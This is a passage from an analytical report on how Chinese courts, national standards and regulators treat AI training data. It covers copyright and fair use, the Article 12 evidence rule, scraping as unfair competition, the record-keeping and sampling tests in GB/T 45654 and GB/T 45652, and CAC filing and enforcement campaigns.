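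The argument from cost is strong for billions of web pages but much weaker for a film library with a single owner. It is also an argument against having to ask permission, not against having to pay. Under a statutory licence, developers could use works without asking but would have to pay a set fee. Cai and Qiu mention this as an alternative to fair use that lawmakers and courts still have to consider.

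The commentary also records three objections to free training:

1. A model may reproduce works from its training data or generate content that competes with them.
2. Training varies too much for a single rule, since protection may depend on the type of training and whether it is commercial.
3. The Copyright Law and its regulations leave no room for training among the permitted uses.

Reproduction in outputs is a real problem, but courts can deal with it at the output stage, as all three sets of judgments did. Competition is harder to deal with there, because a model that writes passable romance novels may reduce romance novelists' income without copying a sentence from any of them, and a test of substantial similarity does not cover that harm. The second objection is sound, but it supports writing a rule with conditions, or waiting, rather than either side's position.

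The third objection is the hardest for a court to answer, because judges cannot add an item to Article 24. The thirteenth item lets the State Council provide for further uses by administrative regulation, so it could permit some kinds of training without amending the Copyright Law. The Interim Measures could not do this, because they are departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations.

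MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reports that Hu Kaizhong, a law professor and deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, thinks most training in China does not qualify as fair use. He has the better case on the text of Article 24. Developers' best argument is the Shanghai appeal court's theory that training isn't reproduction, because it avoids Article 24.

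### The evidence rule in Article 12

Article 12 of the Opinions deals with AI-generated content that infringes copyright. Nobody is exempt from liability merely because AI generated the content. Judges are to consider the type of service, who supplied the training data, how much each party took part, what precautions they took and who profited when dividing responsibility among the developer, provider and user.

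The article also changes what each side has to prove. Suppose an illustrator finds that an image generator produces a fox much like the one in her picture books.

1. She has to provide initial evidence that this particular system generated the picture and that the picture is substantially similar to hers. She does not have to prove what was in the training data.
2. If the developer denies infringement, the court must order it to produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li Jian said that the developer should also supply supporting scientific theory where necessary.
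3. The developer may be able to show that her books were never in the data, which would suggest that the resemblance is a coincidence. If they were, it has lost that explanation and may have to argue that its use was lawful.

Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An that this was the biggest breakthrough in the provisions on intellectual property and amounted to compulsory disclosure. It makes good records important, because a developer that cannot say where its images came from will struggle to prove that the fox was not among them. A company that only rents a model, like the operator in Guangzhou, will probably have to ask its supplier for those records.

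But the rule applies only when the model produces a recognisable copy. If a developer trained on all the illustrator's books and the model never draws anything like her fox, she has no similar picture to show the court and cannot use Article 12 to find out what is in the dataset. The rule therefore helps most with famous characters, which people often ask models to draw, and least with the ordinary text and pictures that make up most of a training set.

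### Scraping as unfair competition

A website operator may have a claim even when it owns no copyright in what a crawler takes. Users write the reviews on a restaurant site, for instance, and many are too short or plain to be protected works. The operator can instead rely on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Article 13 of the 2025 revision forbids businesses from using improper means, such as getting around technical protections, to obtain or use data that others lawfully hold.

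叶 and colleagues explain that courts protect a large, distinctive and commercially valuable collection of data as a business interest, but not as full property. Judges ask whether the scraper harmed the data holder's competitive interests, breached business ethics and good faith, and disrupted competition by using the data to gain an advantage. In practice, the outcome depends heavily on whether the scraper's product replaces the original.

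In Guiding Case 262, one of the Supreme People's Court's model cases on data rights, a company scraped a platform's data without permission from the platform or its users. The court found unfair competition because the resulting service substantially replaced the platform's own. In another case, a company scraped data from a simulated stock-trading platform and sold its members a service that automatically copied the trades with real money. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court awarded 19.5 million yuan, 390 times the damages in the Medusa case.

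Neither company had scraped data to train a general-purpose model, so the comparison with AI developers is inexact. A developer's liability could depend on how its product uses the scraped text. A chatbot that learned Chinese grammar from restaurant reviews does not replace the review site, but one that uses those reviews to recommend restaurants might, particularly if diners stop visiting the site. In either case, a developer that bypassed a login page or a block on crawlers to get the text would be in a weaker position.

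### Article 16 and lawfully acquired datasets

Developers also want protection against scraping by their rivals. Article 16 of the Opinions requires courts to protect the data interests of developers who lawfully collect, generate or buy data, derive it from other data, or obtain it under licence. Copyright also protects datasets that qualify as compilations or other types of work.

*“说法”特别策划* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a company that spent nearly three years collecting speech recordings, then found part of its dataset on another firm's website, where registered users could download it. Copyright might not help the first company much. It protects a compilation only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original, and recordings sorted by speaker and length may not qualify, however much they cost to make. The more general protection for data interests covers this gap.

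The protection applies only to data that was acquired lawfully. A developer that copied a million novels without a licence may have spent heavily on cleaning and organising them. If a rival steals the dataset, the rival can argue that the developer never acquired it lawfully, and a judge may then have to decide whether the copying infringed copyright, which is the question the court declined to answer. A developer that paid for licences avoids this argument.

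The government seems to want more developers to pay for data. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidance on data for AI. Xinhua reports that it would encourage paying for data and apply data property rights to AI training. AI companies would also have to respect copyright and trade secrets, according to the financial outlet Caiwen's *国家数据局* (2026). As agency guidance, the document could not add training to the uses Article 24 permits.

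## How the standards test training data, and how the rules are enforced

A court examines a dataset only after somebody sues, but regulators can examine it earlier because a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public usually has to file the service with the CAC. Two national standards describe what the company's training data should look like when it files. They set strict requirements for records but do little to detect unlicensed works. Few public cases show regulators punishing anyone over training data.

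### What a filing involves

Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most public chatbots, must file. The provider applies through its local cyberspace office. If a company's app only calls a model that another provider has filed, the company registers the app with that office instead. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had registered by 31 October 2026. An app that is already online must display the name of its model and the filing number.

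The introduction to GB/T 45654 says the standard supports filing. Providers can use it to assess themselves, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. It is only a recommended standard, but several of its clauses repeat duties the Interim Measures already impose on providers. The companies that helped draft it include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, the company that iQiyi is suing.

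### Records for each source of data

A provider has to sample each source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider must not use the source. Appendix A lists 29 kinds of such information, from incitement to subvert the state to infringement of intellectual property.

The records a provider must keep depend on where the data came from. Appendix B, which sets out reference methods for assessment, specifies how many of these records an assessor should check.

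| Source | What the provider needs | What the assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the licence, or an authorisation document | At least 10% of the datasets |
| The provider's own collection, including scraping | Collection records, and no data that others have marked off limits | At least 1,000 items for records of time and source, then 100 of those for off-limits data |
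| Purchases and partnerships | A valid contract, and the supplier's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety, which the provider must review | At least 10% of the transactions |
| What users type in | A record of the user's authorisation | At least 10% of the inputs, or 1,000 items |

Some open-source datasets contain only links to pictures or pages. The standard treats whatever a provider downloads from those links as data the provider collected itself, so the licence on the list of links is not enough.

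The ban on off-limits data covers pages that a website has closed to crawlers through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch, or through other technical restrictions. It also covers personal information that someone has refused to let others collect. The rule on blocked pages gives website operators a simple way to opt out of training, but it does much less for authors. For example, a novelist can't edit the robots.txt file of a pirate site that hosts their book.

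The check on this ban is also weak. If 1% of a provider's scraped items were off limits, a random sample of 100 items would miss all of them about 37% of the time. The assessor would also need each site's robots.txt as it was on the day of the crawl, and the standard doesn't explicitly require providers to keep a copy.

### The consent clauses

The clause on ordinary personal information repeats Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which accepts consent or another legal ground. A second clause requires separate consent or another legal ground for sensitive information.

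An English translation of the standard makes its consent rule stricter than the Chinese original. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published this translation of SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) in May 2026. In both consent clauses, the translation uses "and" where the Chinese has 或者 ("or"), so a provider would need consent even if it had another legal ground. Appendix B also uses 或者 in Chinese, but CSET translates it correctly there, so the clauses and their test appear to conflict only in English. XJTLU also reads the rule as "and", which may explain its cautious advice on scraping.

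The clause on ordinary personal information uses "or", so the PIPL's ground for public information counts as another legal ground, and the clause fits Article 6 of the 2026 Opinions. The clause on sensitive information is closer to the looser reading of the PIPL because it allows alternatives to separate consent, but a recommended standard can't determine what a statute means.

### What a sample of 4,000 can find

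Under Appendix B, the assessor checks personal information item by item. The assessor first checks at least 1,000 items, or 10%, of the data the provider knows to contain personal information, and does the same for sensitive information. The assessor then draws at least 4,000 items from the whole training set to look for personal information the provider may have missed, and another 4,000 to look for sensitive information. The provider fails if even one item lacks a legal basis.

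That sounds severe, but how severe it is depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a share *p* of all items contains personal information without a legal basis, and the assessor recognises every instance. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^4000:

- If *p* is 0.1%, or one item in a thousand, the chance is about 2%, so the provider will almost certainly fail.
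- If *p* is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, the chance is about 67%, so the provider will probably pass.

In a dataset of a billion items, 0.01% is 100,000 items. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, an assessor would have to read about 30,000 items. The test should therefore catch a developer that hardly filtered its data, but it will often miss the items that a reasonably good filter lets through.

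Assuming that the assessor recognises every instance is optimistic. An assessor who finds a real person's name on a public web page still has to decide whether training on it stays within a "reasonable scope", and even judges have only a list of factors to decide that. The standard also doesn't define an "item". A provider that counts each sentence as an item gives the assessor far less to read than one that counts whole pages.

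### Switching off training on conversations

A provider that trains on what users type must let them turn this off. If the switch is a menu option, users must be able to reach it from the main screen in no more than four clicks. The provider must also tell users prominently whether it collects their inputs for training and how to stop it.

The assessor uses the switch and checks that the displayed status changes to "not collecting". This reasonably tests the interface, but it might not reveal that inputs were still reaching the training set. The clause also doesn't address conversations the provider collected before the user found the switch.

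### Intellectual property

GB/T 45654 requires a provider to have rules for managing intellectual property in training data and to put a named person in charge of them. The provider must not infringe others' lawful rights. It must offer a channel for complaints and update its rules in response to complaints and national policy. Its user agreement must warn users about the intellectual property risks of generated content.

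To test this, the assessor:

1. reads the rules and interviews the person in charge;
2. reads the technical plan for dealing with infringement and enters test questions to see how the service handles them;
3. looks for the complaint channel and for records of updates to the rules;
4. reads the user agreement.

None of these steps involves searching the dataset for unlicensed works. A developer that had trained on a million pirated novels could pass if its paperwork was in order, its manager answered the interview questions satisfactorily, and its model did not reproduce the novels when prompted. This is convenient for a regulator while the courts have yet to decide whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, because assessors can avoid ruling on the question themselves.

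The general test of content could in theory catch some of them. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor reviews at least 4,000 items by hand and runs software over at least 10% of the total, looking for illegal and unhealthy information. That category includes infringement of intellectual property, so an assessor could count a pirated film against the provider. But the provider passes if 96% of the items the assessor reviews and 98% of those the software checks are clean. The standard's keyword library for such checks need only cover discrimination and content contrary to "socialist core values", so an assessor would have to recognise a pirated novel some other way.

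### The companion standard on training data

GB/T 45652 covers only pre-training and fine-tuning data, but in more detail. SAMR issued the final text in April 2025. It differs in important ways from the March 2024 draft that CSET translated as SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024).

For pre-training data, the final text requires a provider to record the web address of each site it collects from and to attach source information to each sample. An assessor checks at least 1,000 samples from each type of source. Each kind of data must have at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it. A "source" presumably means something broader than a single website, because otherwise the 1% minimum would limit each kind of data to 100 sites and rule out any ordinary web crawl.

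Fine-tuning data has to meet the same requirements and some extra ones. A provider that fine-tunes on another model's output must record that model's supplier and version, and when the output was obtained. For both kinds of data, the provider must delete a person's information on request within a set time. The standard recommends making the data unrecoverable by overwriting it or destroying the storage, but doesn't mention what a trained model may have retained.

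Like GB/T 45654, the final text allows developers to collect personal information with consent or on another legal ground, but its test checks only for a record of the person's authorisation, or of separate authorisation for sensitive information. A developer who lawfully relies on the PIPL's ground for public information would have no such record and would fail the test if it were read literally. The draft's test accepted other legal grounds, so the drafters either tightened the test deliberately or left those grounds out by mistake. For fine-tuning, the stricter approach looks deliberate, because the requirement also calls for authorisation for any personal information that remains after filtering.

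SAMR issued the standard more than a year before the 2026 Opinions, and the test needs revising to match them. Until then, a provider that relies on public information would be wise to record its legal ground for each source and be ready to argue that the requirement prevails over the test.

GB/T 45652 is stricter than GB/T 45654 on intellectual property. A provider that finds infringing data before training must not use it, and should pay particular attention to copyright where the data includes literary, artistic or scientific works. An assessor samples at least 1,000 processed items to check whether the provider has recorded the main infringement risks and dealt with them. The draft required only 100 items for this check, but it also required an assessor to verify the accuracy of the provider's risk records against at least 4,000 items. The final text omits that second check.

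It also requires filters for infringing images, audio and video, but its clause on text mentions only private and sensitive information. It therefore protects novelists and journalists less than illustrators and film studios.

### Campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC enforces many of its rules through campaigns that last several months. It began one against AI misuse on 30 April 2025. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* lists the use of information that infringes intellectual property or privacy rights as one of the campaign's targets. The first phase was to tackle AI technology at its source, so this target probably included training data.

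The published results mostly concerned matters other than training data. By late June 2025, regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) mentions face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels. Platforms in Shanghai took down about 2,700 AI agents, and TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists unregistered AI services among the six targets there.

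The second campaign, which began in April 2026, targeted training data more directly. Xinhua reports that in the first phase, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine non-compliant open-source datasets. They also acted against data poisoning and models that providers had not filed. Zhejiang's cyberspace office ordered corrections that covered the safety of training data. The removal of the nine datasets is the clearest sign that regulators sometimes act against training data itself, but the announcement does not include the datasets' names or the reasons for their removal. They may have contained banned political content rather than illegally collected novels or phone numbers.

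The second phase targeted false information, violent content, impersonation and harm to minors. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports action against more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

### Named apps and penalties

Zhipu and Moonshot AI are the best-known AI companies to face public criticism over data. In May 2025 the National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 mobile apps, including their chatbots Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, for collecting personal information illegally. According to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), the apps had collected more data than users authorised, or data unrelated to the service. The complaint was about data collection, and OECD doesn't mention training.

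On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten recent penalty cases as examples, which Xinhua reproduced. Two involved AI services:

- A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program that generated text and images without the required labels or a safety assessment. Regulators ordered it offline.
- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several large models without a safety assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem.

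Neither case concerned training data. In the closest example on the list, a property company in Chongqing had collected more than 5,000 customers' face records without separate consent, and regulators warned and fined it. They are evidently willing to enforce the PIPL's rules on collection, and an AI developer that collected face data in the same way would have little reason to expect more lenient treatment.

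Refused filings would be better evidence of how strictly regulators apply the standards, but the CAC's notices list only the services that succeed. If a filing was refused over bad training data, only the provider and the regulator might know.

### Whether the standards are enforceable

In the note to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China. CSET somewhat overstates those measures, describing them as procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. The Chinese text accepts other legal grounds for using personal information and doesn't require a licence for every work.

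The filing system is the main evidence against CSET's doubt. If a failed assessment would delay its launch, a provider in a hurry has a strong reason to get its paperwork right. App stores add to the pressure. Xinhua reported that Huawei introduced a dedicated check of filings and labels in its app store during the 2026 campaign.

But this is evidence that regulators enforce filing, which is easier than enforcing what the standards require of a dataset. An official can look up a filing number in seconds, while checking 4,000 items takes much longer and may still miss 100,000 violations. The pace of releases makes the dataset requirements even harder to enforce. GB/T 45654 requires a new assessment after an "important" update, but the provider organises the assessment, and the standard doesn't define "important".
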